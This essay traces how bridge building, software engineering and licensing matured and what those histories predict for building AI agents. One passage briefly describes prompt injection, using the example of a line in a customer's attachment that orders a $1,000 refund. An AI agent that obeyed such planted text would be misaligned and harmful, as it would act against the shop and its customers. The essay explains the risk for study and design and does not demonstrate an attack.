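# How engineering disciplines mature, and what their histories predict for AI agents

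## What it means for an engineering field to mature

Engineering fields tend to begin as craft practice, which relies on individual skill and trial and error, with little written theory. Some later professionalize, meaning that they gain written knowledge, training, standards and some form of accountability for their work, though not necessarily licences. Bridge building, compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions), web security and medical devices all did this, in rather different ways. The field of building AI agents, which are language models that take actions as well as answer questions, has only started to professionalize. The older fields offer some guide to what might advance that process and how long it might take.

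The way builders chose beams shows the change. An early nineteenth-century builder who needed an iron beam could copy one that had held up elsewhere, make it slightly deeper for safety, and test it by piling weights on it. A builder with Carnegie Steel Company's *Pocket Companion* (1903) could look up the beam and span and read off a safe load.

A builder could use such a table without knowing the short calculation behind it. A load W, spread evenly along a beam of length L that rests on its two ends, produces a maximum bending moment of WL/8. The beam can safely resist a moment of f × S, where f is the stress the engineer allows in the steel and S (the section modulus) depends only on the shape of the cross-section. Setting the two moments equal gives a safe load of W = 8fS/L. The 1903 handbook set f at 16,000 pounds per square inch for rolled beams, so a beam with S of 36 cubic inches over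 a span of 20 feet (240 inches) could carry 19,200 pounds.

That is codified knowledge, which means theory, tables, rules or tools that ordinary practitioners can apply. The software engineering researcher Shaw, in *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, treats it as central to engineering because it lets ordinary people do what once took a virtuoso. The table can later become a tool. In one of her examples, Pennsylvania's transport department requires that simple bridges be designed with its own software.

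### What an AI agent is and what its builder decides

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions towards a goal as well as answer questions. Suppose a shop uses one to handle refunds. The model receives a customer's message along with the shop's instructions. It outputs a request to use a tool, for example to look up the order. The surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model replies to the customer, an error occurs or the loop reaches its turn limit.

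OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reduces the design to a model, tools and instructions, but the builder has more to settle than that:

- The model. OpenAI's advice is to start with the most capable one, measure how well it does, and then see whether something smaller and cheaper will serve.
- The instructions, which a company can often adapt from the procedures it already gives its human staff.
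- The tools and the permissions that go with them. Reading an order record is one thing and sending money is another. OpenAI suggests rating each tool low, medium or high risk by whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible and how much money is at stake.
- The tests before release, which the trade calls evals.
- Monitoring afterwards, including the point at which a human takes over (after repeated failures, for instance, or before a large refund).

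Much of what goes into an AI agent is neither ordinary code nor ordinary office routine. Feldt (2026) argues in *The Semi-Executable Stack* that prompts, policies, test harnesses and escalation rules now shape what agents do, and that software engineering has to include engineering them.

Agent builders have no equivalent of a safe-load table, so to learn how often an agent will refund the wrong customer, they have to run it and count. OpenAI sensibly advises starting with guardrails (filters and checks around the model) for the known risks and adding more as failures turn up. Shaw describes Roman bridge building in roughly the same way, as progress by failure and repair. One failure common enough to have a name is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction, such as a line in a customer's attachment ordering a $1,000 refund.

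*From Craft to Constitution* (2025) calls much of present practice "artisanal craft" and considers the argument that it should stay that way because formal frameworks take effort and slow down the experiments that produce the field's fastest advances. The paper accepts this argument for some settings but rejects it for payments, healthcare decisions and autonomous control, where it expects the ongoing harm from unreliability to far outweigh the one-time effort of engineering.

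### Standards, checks and legal duties

A *standard* is a published specification of a product or process that several parties agree to follow. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use a water pipe to illustrate the main choice in writing one. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the rest to the maker, while a design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out a better design in stainless steel. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for innovation. That preference should matter a great deal in a field as young as AI agents.

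A *conformance test* is a fixed set of checks that shows whether a product meets a standard. For the pipe, the tester puts a sample under the stated pressure and sees whether it holds. A pass applies only to what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where testing against a cord safety standard does not check the heating element.

A maker can declare that its own product meets requirements, and for low-risk goods that is often enough. *Certification* is a formal statement by a body other than the maker that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The Energy Star label on efficient appliances in the United States relies on certification. An *external audit* is an outside party's examination of a developer's practices, usually its records and conduct. Six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed with the White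 House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Each of these checks becomes binding only when a *gatekeeper* requires it. A gatekeeper is a body that can keep a product off a market, such as a regulator, a large buyer or a browser maker. The US Federal Communications Commission is the gatekeeper for radio transmitters. It requires a transmitter to have a certificate from a private body that it has approved, and those bodies continue to test samples after certification.

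*Licensing* is a legal rule that only approved people may practise, as with surgeons. People can also hold certificates of skill. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, a government agency awards a licence, which carries legal authority to do the job, while a non-governmental body issues a certificate, which only indicates competence.

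*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm. Under *negligence*, the maker pays only if it was careless. The Ninth Circuit's *FELA—Negligence Defined*, a federal court's definition for injured railway workers' cases, measures carelessness against what a reasonably prudent person would do in like circumstances. A railway is negligent if it skips track inspections that any prudent railway would carry out. Under *strict liability*, the maker pays however careful it was. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) gives the use of explosives as the standard case. The European Union (2024) has also made makers liable for defective software regardless of fault. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) applies this rule to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

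### Three senses of maturity

An engineering field can be called "mature" in three senses. Technical maturity means that practitioners can predict the results of their work before they build it. Institutional maturity means that someone other than the maker checks the work. Occupational closure means that only licensed people may practise. People often treat these as the same thing, but fields frequently have one without another.

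Around 1900, American steel had good prediction but little checking. Each mill published the safe loads for the beams it sold. Engineers still had 28 column formulas to choose from in 1922, and a single national specification came only in 1923. Law is nearly the opposite. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count, 59.8% of Americans in legal occupations held a licence in 2025, but they have no tables for predicting verdicts.

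The same figures are some evidence against treating a licence as the mark of real engineering. In architecture and engineering occupations, 19.1% of people had a licence, compared with 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and technical staff and 6.4% of people in computer and mathematical work. The architecture and engineering group includes drafters and technicians, so 19.1% is not the share of engineers with a licence.

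The distinction matters for agents because a reform can deliver one of these without improving the others. An auditor can establish that a developer ran the tests it promised, but can't predict an agent's failures from its design if nobody knows how to.

In a 2015 talk, summarized in InfoQ's *Software – Is it "Engineering" Yet?*, Shaw argued that a system needs more mature engineering the more damage a failure would do and the less chance a human has to step in before it happens. More automation means less oversight, so it increases the need for engineering. She had medical implants and self-driving cars in mind, but her reasoning also applies to an agent that can send money unattended.

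### The four drivers

A driver is a force that pushes a field towards codified practice. The usual candidates are disasters, standards, liability and certification. There is a theory of how each should work, but each theory holds only under certain conditions.

Disasters help an engineering field mature by exposing wrong assumptions. When a bridge falls and somebody finds out why, builders change the next one. A bad enough failure may also create a sudden public demand for new rules. But if the cause stays unknown, or the owner keeps it quiet, other builders repeat the mistake.

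Standards spread knowledge and make products comparable. A firm that never worked out the safe pressure for a pipe can follow a standard written by those who did, and a buyer can ask for pipes that meet it without having to understand them. This requires that somebody already knows what to write down. A standard written too early can entrench a bad practice or omit an important hazard, for example by covering an appliance's cord but not its heating element.

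Liability works through price, and here the theory is exact. In Shavell's model a firm spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. Some invented numbers for an agent that could do $1 million of harm:

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost | Cost to a firm that can pay at most $200,000 |
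|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| $30,000 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $35,000 | $31,000 |

The best choice is to spend $10,000 on care. Under strict liability, the firm chooses this because it pays the full cost of both care and accidents. Under negligence, it makes the same choice if courts set the required care at $10,000, since meeting the requirement frees it from paying for accidents. But a firm liable only for negligence then pays $10,000 for each deployment that costs society $20,000, so it will deploy too many. Courts also have more to do under negligence, because they must work out what proper care would have been. This is hard in a craft field, and a good standard would help them.

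The last column shows where liability fails. A firm with only $200,000 to lose does better by spending nothing, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. The arithmetic is the same for a rich firm that victims trace and sue only one time in five. Shavell's remedy for the second case is to multiply damages by five, but that does nothing for a firm that cannot pay. He also cites estimates that litigation takes a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. An earlier paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984), names four factors that decide between suing afterwards and regulating beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they would face suit at all, and administrative cost. At least two of these, ability to pay and traceability, seem likely to be problems for agents from small developers.

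Certification helps when buyers cannot see quality for themselves. If a certificate is hard to get without good work, good makers have a reason to seek one and buyers have a reason to pay extra for it. Stahl and Strausz (2017) find that markets are more transparent when sellers request certification than when buyers do, partly because buyers learn something even when a seller chooses not to certify. However, Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat it as an open question whether certifiers report accurately and without bias. A certifier that depends on makers' fees has a reason to be lenient.

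Disclosure, insurance and purchasing rules are related to these drivers and also appear often. In theory, sellers will disclose their quality without being forced to. The best seller publishes its results, buyers think worse of everyone who stays silent, the next best then publishes, and so on down. Dranove and Jin ask why this so often fails to happen, and when governments should require disclosure. Insurance can pass the pressure of liability on to the firm if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and price its cover accordingly. If it can't, Shavell expects the insurer to offer only partial cover and the firm to take somewhat less care than it should. Purchasing rules let a large customer exclude suppliers that don't meet its requirements.

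### What kinds of evidence there are

Histories of bridges and boilers, compilers, web security and medical devices can show that a driver has worked at least once, what order the steps came in, and how long the lag was between an event and a later step, such as a rule made in response. They cannot establish a general law, because four cases are too few and these four are well known partly because they matured. A fair sample would include trades that stayed crafts or disappeared. The drivers also tend to arrive together. When a collapse leads to an inquiry, the inquiry to a standard, and the standard to a court's idea of reasonable care, it is hard to say which of them made later bridges safer.

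Statistical work is better suited to that question. In a field experiment, researchers decide who faces a new rule or inspection. In a natural experiment, they compare groups affected by a change in law or circumstance with groups that weren't. But even a reliable estimate for one rule in one industry may not apply to software that acts on its own.

The evidence on AI agents themselves comes from surveys of builders, reliability tests, and a growing record of laws and incidents (events in which a system causes harm or comes close to it). This evidence is the most direct but covers the shortest time. It can show which drivers have begun to affect agents, but so far it can barely show whether those drivers have made agents safer.

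## Theories of how a craft becomes an engineering discipline

Computer scientists who study how fields mature have mostly looked at how knowledge grows and spreads, while sociologists have mostly looked at how people in an occupation gain control over their work. These approaches lead to rather different forecasts. Software engineering is a good test case because its founders set out in 1968 to turn a craft into an engineering discipline, and there are decent records of what followed.

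### Shaw's model

Shaw (1990), in *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software*, examined older engineering fields to see what software engineering might become. She concluded that it was not yet a true engineering discipline but could be one. Her model has four steps:

1. Craft. Roman bridge builders, for example, did not use mathematics to choose a size or shape, although their construction methods lasted until the nineteenth century.
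2. Commercial production. Firms make the product routinely. McConnell (2001), in *Art, Science, and Engineering*, describes good firms at this stage as relying on well-trained staff and familiar practices, which they change a little at a time.
3. Science. Production runs into problems that trial and error can't solve. If enough money depends on them, researchers start to develop a theory.
4. Engineering. The theory becomes good enough to help people who build things, and they now have to learn both theory and practice.

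McConnell places Reims Cathedral, finished in about 1290, in the commercial stage. He points out that modern builders could build a cathedral like it, but medieval builders could not have built the Sydney Opera House.

The link from commerce to science is the most distinctive part of the model, and Shaw gives several examples from software. Model checking, in which a tool searches a program's possible states automatically, arose because some programs have far too many states for anyone to test. Firms with huge data sets needed to spread one computation over many machines, which led to a technique called MapReduce.

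Her main example is bridges. According to her slides, engineers had good theories of forces and bending by 1700 but did not formally analyse a whole bridge structure until about 1850, which makes the step from science to engineering look extremely slow. But the slides date Coulomb and Navier's work on bending to the early eighteenth century, which must be a mistake, because Coulomb did his in the 1770s and Navier his in the 1820s. With the correct dates, it seems that most of the time went into developing the theory, and that engineers applied it within a few decades.

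Shaw also gives four marks of engineering:

- Limited time, knowledge and resources force engineers to make trade-offs.
- The best codified knowledge available, preferably science, shapes their designs.
- Reference material gives them access to what others have learned, as the steel company's beam tables did.
- Analysis of a design predicts the properties of the finished product.

Trade-offs are weak evidence that a craft has become an engineering discipline, since craftsmen also run short of time and money. Prediction is the hardest criterion to meet and probably the one customers would care about most.

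### How software measured up

In autumn 1968 the NATO Science Committee brought together about 50 programmers, computer scientists and industry leaders to discuss the "software crisis" (Gibbs, 1994, *Software's Chronic Crisis*). Software was late, over budget and often not what the customer had specified. The meeting spread the phrase "software engineering", which Shaw calls an aspiration rather than a description.

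Gibbs found that software engineering was still an aspiration 26 years later. The Software Engineering Institute, a military-funded research centre, had a five-level scale for how well an organisation manages software development. Of the 261 organisations that evaluators had rated, about 75% were at the bottom level, with no formal process and no measurements of their work. Among the exceptions was the team behind the space shuttle's on-board software, which could reliably predict how many bugs would turn up in each new version. That comes close to meeting Shaw's criterion of prediction.

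Shaw later said, in slides from about 2016, that programmers had codified knowledge in tools, frameworks and answers on self-help forums. But she said handbooks took too long to publish, standards were relatively weak, and guidance on choosing between designs was largely missing.

All this fits Shaw's model, but the model is hard to disprove because it doesn't specify how long each step should take. A defender can always say that a slow field still lacks the science it needs. The model also largely leaves out management. In 1988 Raytheon's equipment division began spending $1 million a year on better inspection and testing guidelines and on training its 400 programmers to follow them. Productivity more than doubled, and one analysis found that each dollar spent saved $7.80 in rework. Judging by Gibbs's account, none of this required a new theory. Shaw accepts that a field needs management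 as well as codified knowledge, but her four steps don't show where management fits.

### Redwine and Riddle's 15 to 20 years

Redwine and Riddle (1985), in *Software Technology Maturation*, did put a clock on the process. They studied 17 software technologies, from broad areas such as compiler construction to single products such as the Unix operating system. They also included military procedures, such as an Air Force regulation on developing and acquiring software. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, sets out the six phases that they used:

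1. Basic research. People investigate ideas and try to state the problem.
2. Concept formulation. A key idea exists, and people discuss it informally or publish solutions to parts of the problem.
3. Development and extension. Somebody has presented a clear solution, and others try it out.
4. Internal enhancement and exploration. A usable version exists, and the group that developed it applies it to real problems.
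5. External enhancement and exploration. People outside the group do the same.
6. Popularization. The technology is of production quality and spreads, with milestones at 40% and 70% of its potential users.

Redwine and Riddle found that a technology typically took 15 to 20 years to mature. The average was 17 years, and the range was 11 to 23. The title of Riddle (1984), *The magic number eighteen plus or minus three*, suggests that Riddle had reached a similar figure a year earlier.

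Pfleeger (1998) and Shaw, in *What makes good research in software engineering?*, both describe the 15 to 20 years as running from concept formulation to the point where a technology is ready for popularization. That leaves out the basic research beforehand and much of the spread afterwards. Pfleeger also reports an average of 7.5 years between a developed technology and wide availability. If that average is comparable with the 17-year one, more than half of the 17 years was spent turning an idea into something that worked.

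There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. Locklear reproduces dated phases for 14 of the technologies, and only six of them had reached popularization by 1985. If the average covers only technologies that had already reached that phase, it is too low because it leaves out the slower ones. The sample also mixes very different things, such as an Air Force regulation and a programming technique, which have no obvious reason to spread at the same speed. Redwine and Riddle themselves thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others.

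Popularization also requires less adoption than the term implies. Redwine and Riddle dated the popularization of software engineering to 1983, eleven years before Gibbs reported that three quarters of the rated organisations had no formal process.

Their findings on what speeds a technology up may be more useful than the average. They thought it almost pointless to push a technology that lacked a recognised need, training and committed managers. Contracts could slow adoption or, by requiring the technology, speed it up. Adoption could be almost instant when people already badly wanted the technology. A large enough organisation can also order adoption, as the US Air Force did when it told all its software developers to reach level three of the five-level scale by 1998.

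### Wilensky and Abbott on professions

Sociologists have instead asked how an occupation comes to control its own work. Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, compared the histories of 18 occupations and found a typical sequence. People start doing the work full time, and then somebody founds a training school. Practitioners form an association, which campaigns for a licence, and eventually they adopt a formal code of ethics. Newer occupations often departed from this order, which Wilensky attributed to struggles over power and status.

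Wilensky thought very few occupations would ever have the authority of medicine or law, partly because of the kind of knowledge they had. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) described this explanation as his most original point. If an occupation's knowledge is too general, the public thinks it already knows it, and if the knowledge is too narrow and specific, it is easy to program. The best basis for exclusive control is a mixture of book learning and judgement that people can only pick up under supervision. Wilensky was astonished by how many leaders of professional associations read his original article and asked him to help them achieve professional status, which he declined to do.

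Wilensky's argument conflicts with Shaw's. On Wilensky's account, putting knowledge into tables and tools that anyone can use weakens the case for letting only licensed people do the work. Pennsylvania's bridge design software, an achievement by Shaw's standards, would therefore threaten the bridge designer's position. Bridge designers have kept their licences, so the effect can't be overwhelming, but Wilensky's argument still suggests that technical maturity may hinder occupational closure.

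In Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988), professions compete for jurisdiction, the accepted right to deal with a certain kind of problem. How an occupation develops therefore depends on its rivals as well as on its members' knowledge, and Abbott proposes no fixed sequence. An occupation can claim jurisdiction in law, in public opinion or in the workplace, and may succeed in one of these but fail in another.

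### The attempt to license software engineers

Texas has reserved the professional title of engineer for licence holders since 1937. In the 1990s software companies began to offer titles such as "certified system engineer", which worried the state engineering boards, according to Communications of the ACM. In June 1998 the Texas board became the first state board to vote to license software engineers.

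The computer scientist David Parnas was a prominent supporter of licensing. He argued that engineers in older fields succeed because they have learned the mathematics and rules of their work and know they could lose their licence for breaking those rules. Software developers had no agreed core of knowledge like this. Parnas wanted them to agree on a small one, and he complained that existing attempts tried to collect every belief about software development.

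The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, came out against licensing software engineers in May 1999. *Not Now, Not Like This*, in Communications of the ACM, gives its reasons. When an ACM panel asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, the board cited public safety. But the panel knew of no test that could show a person would write safe programs, and programs had no equivalent of building codes. The Texas scheme also covered only consultants, not employees of the companies that made safety-critical systems.

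In June 2000 the ACM went further and withdrew from the software engineering committee it ran with the IEEE Computer Society, because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. According to Communications of the ACM, the ACM's council expected people to treat a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce dependable software, and thought the field was too immature to give that assurance.

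The main disagreement was over whether a field should mature before licensing its practitioners or whether licensing could help it mature. Some members of the ACM's panel hoped that it would. The council decided that the possible harm outweighed the possible good. It also set up a task force on other ways to make safety-critical software safe, led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who has compared software with early steam boilers. The software engineer Barry Boehm wanted something in between. In a statement that a reader quoted in Communications of the ACM, he said that the ACM should not endorse premature licensing but should work with its sponsors to limit the damage.

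There was also a dispute over professional territory, much as Abbott would expect. Two Canadian engineering bodies sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for running a software engineering programme outside its college of engineering. Several members of the ACM's council worried that bodies dependent on licensing fees would see software practitioners as a growth market, since the traditional engineering fields were attracting relatively fewer recruits.

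A 1999 bill to halt Texas's licensing of software engineers died in committee. By May 2002, the state had 44 licensed software engineers, according to *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* in Communications of the ACM. Licensing had gone smoothly partly because applicants with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, could skip the exams. The article, written by someone who had advised the Texas board, guessed that a dedicated exam might be ten years or more away.

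It took eleven. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which sets the exams for US engineering licences, first offered one in software in 2013. The first five sittings drew 81 candidates in total. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares the first-time takers for exams held once a year:

| Exam | First-time takers |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
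| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software (April 2017) | 15 |

In February 2018 the NCEES board decided to drop the exam after the April 2019 sitting. The total of 81 therefore leaves out the last two sittings. For April 2018, NCEES counted 19 registrations, while the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) reported 17 approved candidates.

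Tim Miller of NCEES doubted that many people with software engineering degrees were taking the general Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which comes before the specialist one. IEEE-USA InSight also described the general exam as an obstacle, since many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it. Years earlier, the ACM had complained that candidates would have to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Miller's other explanation was that it is hard to get people to take an exam if the state boards aren't regulating the profession. This seems more important, because people will study unfamiliar subjects if they need a license to work.

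Wilensky's sequence fits only part of this history. Software engineering acquired full-time practitioners, degree programmes, associations and work on a code of ethics, but not in his order. The ACM dates from 1947, two decades before the NATO conference, and the licence never became common. His broader forecast, that few occupations would gain exclusive control, has held up well. Abbott's account better explains the lawsuit and the fight over the word "engineer". It also fits the outcome in Texas, where the engineering board won in law but very few people in the workplace needed the licence it offered.

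None of this is evidence that licences fail to make software safer. So few people ever held one that nobody could find out.

### What the theories predict for agents

Of these theorists, only Redwine and Riddle gave numbers, so the dates for the others' predictions have to be somewhat arbitrary. The dates are still useful because a prediction without a deadline can never be shown to be wrong.

If Shaw is right, trial and error won't make agents dependable enough where failures are expensive. The losses should push researchers to develop a theory that lets builders estimate how often an agent will fail before they run it. Her model would look wrong if, by 2040, businesses routinely let agents move large sums unattended, with acceptable losses, while builders still had to run each agent and count its mistakes to find its failure rate. That is quite possible, because better underlying models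 can make agents more dependable without their builders understanding them any better. Bridge builders also benefited from better materials, but those arrived much less often than new models, which come out every few months.

Redwine and Riddle's pattern is more fairly tested on a method for building agents well, such as a defence against prompt injection, than on agents as products, which have already spread much faster than its quickest case. The pattern's minimum is 11 years, so a defence that researchers first proposed in 2023 should not be ready for general use before 2034. If most builders rely on one before then, and it works, the pattern doesn't hold for agents. Redwine and Riddle thought that strong demand could make adoption almost instant, which could explain the speed, but the 11-year minimum would still be wrong.

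Wilensky's account implies that agent builders will get courses, associations and codes of ethics but no compulsory licence. Much of what they know goes into software that others can reuse, so their knowledge gives them little basis for keeping others out of the work. The account would be wrong if, by 2040, the European Union or a large US state barred unlicensed people from building ordinary business agents and enforced the ban.

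Abbott's theory suggests watching who claims the right to check agents. Accountants, lawyers, security specialists and engineering boards could each make a case for having it, and each would have reason to object to the others. If no established profession has sought an exclusive right to audit or approve agents by 2036, or if one gets it without opposition, his theory will have been little help here. If Texas is any guide, the right will matter little unless regulators or large customers require the winner's signature.

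## How bridges and boilers were made safer after disasters

Shaw's account of bridges is mostly about the growth of theory. Sometimes disasters also led to improvements: a bridge fell or a boiler exploded, an inquiry found out why, and a new rule stopped it from happening again. This happened less often than people suppose. Some well-known rules and institutions had little to do with any disaster, and some disasters led to laws that didn't work.

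### Five bridge failures

In the 1840s British railway engineers often built bridges from cast-iron beams. Foundries rarely cast beams longer than about 30 feet, so builders joined several end to end and added wrought-iron ties for safety. The longest such bridge crossed the River Dee with a span of almost 100 feet. The government inspector disliked the design but approved it in 1846 because so many similar bridges seemed to be working, according to the engineer and historian Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004).

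The Dee Bridge collapsed in 1847, just after workers loaded gravel onto it. The forensic engineer Brady explains that the beams twisted and buckled sideways, and that the ties worsened this by squeezing and bending the beams. An inquest led to a royal commission on the use of iron in railway bridges.

The Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm in December 1879, taking a train and its 75 passengers into the river. The court of inquiry blamed cross-bracing that was too weak for the wind. The designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have hit the bridge that night. A more recent study of photographs of the wreckage suggests that metal fatigue from passing trains had also broken many of the bracing's fastenings.

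Engineers applied the lesson from the Tay by adopting a design wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot for the Forth Bridge near Edinburgh, according to Griggs in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*. Bouch lost that job, and his successors built a massive cantilever bridge instead of the light suspension bridge he had designed. In a cantilever bridge, an arm reaches out over the water from each main pier, an anchor arm behind the pier balances it, and a suspended span joins the tips of the two outer arms.

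The Forth Bridge's success made the cantilever a popular choice for long railway spans, and the bridge over the St Lawrence near Quebec was to be the longest of all. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. Peter Szlapka, who designed the steelwork, kept using his weight estimate for the shorter span when he designed the anchor arms. Brady reports that the real weight was 18% higher than calculated. By the time this was discovered, it was too late to redesign the anchor arms. Cooper calculated that the extra weight raised the stresses by about 7% and decided that the bridge could bear it.

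Cooper had already raised the allowed stress in the steel by much more than 7%. The usual limit was 16,000 pounds per square inch, the figure in the 1903 Carnegie handbook. He allowed 21,000 for one standard train load and 24,000 for a heavier one, which are 31% and 50% above the usual limit. He also cut the assumed wind pressure from 56 pounds per square foot to 30, although wind played no part in the collapse.

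The Quebec Bridge failed at the lower chords, the bottom edges of its arms, which were under great compression. Each chord consisted of several tall ribs of steel plate joined by light strips called latticing. Once a compressed member bows a little, the load tends to bow it further. Ribs resist this far better when they act together as one thick column than when they bend separately, but the latticing was too weak to hold them together. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* (Pearson and Delatte, 2006) reports that the official inquiry considered this weakness the main cause of the failure.

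In August 1907 the site inspector, Norman McLure, found one rib of a lower chord 2¼ inches out of line, up from ¾ inch little more than a week earlier. The bridge company thought the bend had been there all along. McLure took a train to New York to see Cooper, who telegraphed the company on 29 August to add no more load. The message never reached the site. The bridge collapsed that afternoon, before any train had crossed it, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it.

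The Royal Commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and Szlapka, but it also found that nobody knew enough about steel columns to design such a bridge economically. Engineers could build a safe one only by using a lot more steel, and 15 years later they still hadn't agreed on a column formula. Griggs concludes that large projects need independent review and inspectors with real authority. Cooper had refused to let anyone review his work because he thought being reviewed would make him a subordinate.

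The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State fell in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Its deck was unusually narrow and light for a suspension bridge. The deck was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio for New York's George Washington Bridge, and weighed less than a fifth as much per foot as that bridge's deck. The designers had not considered that wind could set such a deck moving and keep adding to the motion.

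Earlier engineers had known that wind could destroy suspension bridges. In the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied such failures and used stiff trusses and extra cables to keep his own decks steady. These worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and left out the trusses and cables. The investigation found that the Tacoma design followed the accepted practice of its day, so it would presumably have met a code based on that practice. The only death was a dog's, but the collapse prompted years of research into wind and slender structures. The replacement bridge had stiffening trusses.

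The collapse of the Silver Bridge, which crossed the Ohio River between West Virginia and Ohio, led to the clearest change in the law. The bridge hung from chains of eyebars, steel bars with a hole at each end for a connecting pin. On 15 December 1967 one eyebar broke, and nothing else could carry its load. The whole bridge fell in rush-hour traffic, killing 46 people. *Happy 50th Anniversary*, a Federal Highway Administration history by Hartmann and Weingroff, reports that the crack that started the collapse was a tenth of an inch deep.

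Congress held hearings, and on 23 August 1968 President Johnson signed a highway act that called for national bridge inspection standards. The standards, issued on 27 April 1971, required states to have trained inspectors examine bridges on federally aided highways at least every two years and write a report on each one. Before the collapse, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), inspectors had no proper training and mostly looked for repairs that maintenance crews needed to make.

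The new inspection rule only partly addressed the failure that prompted it. An inspector could easily miss a crack that small, and until 1988 the standards had no special requirements for bridges that could collapse if one part broke. Better designs with spare load paths and visible joints probably did as much as inspection to prevent a repeat. Hartmann and Weingroff call the inspection programme an overwhelming success, but their agency runs it and they don't compare the number of collapses before and after 1971.

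### What the Quebec collapse did not cause

Brady writes that two American standards bodies formed in the aftermath of the Quebec collapse: the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), which publishes the national specification for steel buildings, and the American Association of State Highway Officials (AASHO). Both were founded after 1907, but there is little evidence of any other connection to the collapse.

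AISC's centennial account of its history begins with a committee that steel fabricators formed in 1917 to help with the war effort. When the committee's leaders met in 1919 to disband it, some fabricators insisted on a new association to promote their industry. They wanted to sell more steel, which was harder because each mill made its own shapes. The preface to the 1923 specification, quoted in *Structural engineering for the 80s and beyond*, gives the aim as "promoting uniform practice in the industry".

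State highway officials founded AASHO in Washington in December 1914. According to Public Roads (2001), a US Department of Transportation magazine, they wanted a place to discuss technical and legal matters and draft a bill for federal road money. The association, now called AASHTO, still lists that legislation among the main reasons it was founded.

None of these histories mentions the Quebec collapse. The engineers who wrote the 1923 specification must have known about it, and it may have influenced what they wrote. But the desire to sell steel and to get money for roads is enough to explain why the two bodies exist.

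In 1907, Wyoming passed the first American law to license engineers. It was a response to bad maps, not to the Quebec disaster. Anyone who wanted state water for irrigation had to file a map with the state engineer, Clarence Johnston. According to McGuirt's *The Professional Engineering Century* (2007), lawyers and notaries were doing the surveyors' work and getting it wrong. Johnston and some colleagues wrote the bill, and within months of its passage he reported "a most astonishing change" in the maps. ASCE Texas' *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* says the problem was mining permits, but in that account too, unqualified people were filing the paperwork.

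Disasters led to some of the later laws for licensing engineers. California set up its board in 1929, the year after the St Francis Dam failed and killed more than 500 people. In 1937, months after a gas explosion killed about 300 people at a school, Texas created the board that would later try to license software engineers. But 29 jurisdictions had licensing boards by 1932, so disasters probably affected when some states acted more than whether they did.

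### A major failure every 30 years

In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They noticed that major bridge failures had come about 30 years apart. Brady, who leaves out the Silver Bridge, gives the dates as 1847 (Dee), 1879 (Tay), 1907 (Quebec), 1940 (Tacoma Narrows) and about 1970, when two steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction, one in Wales and one in Australia.

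Sibly and Walker also found a common pattern. Engineers made a successful type of bridge longer or lighter, until a factor that had hardly mattered in the early versions became critical. There were usually warnings, which the designers missed or ignored. In their words, a designer "simply extended the design method once too often". Thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with what the last one knew, but Sibly and Walker offered the interval only as a point for discussion.

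Petroski developed this into a cycle of boldness and caution. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) explains that a disaster makes designers cautious, so they adopt a new type of bridge and design it carefully from fundamentals. When it succeeds, they become complacent and eventually push the design beyond its safe limits.

In the early 1990s Petroski used the pattern to suggest that another major failure might come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers. No such bridge fell, but Petroski then argued in American Scientist that two footbridges fulfilled the prediction. Both closed because they swayed, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris on its opening day in 1999 and London's Millennium Bridge three days after it opened in June 2000. Walkers push a bridge slightly from side to side at half the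 rate of their footsteps, and both bridges naturally swayed at about that rate. As the deck moved, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the deck move more.

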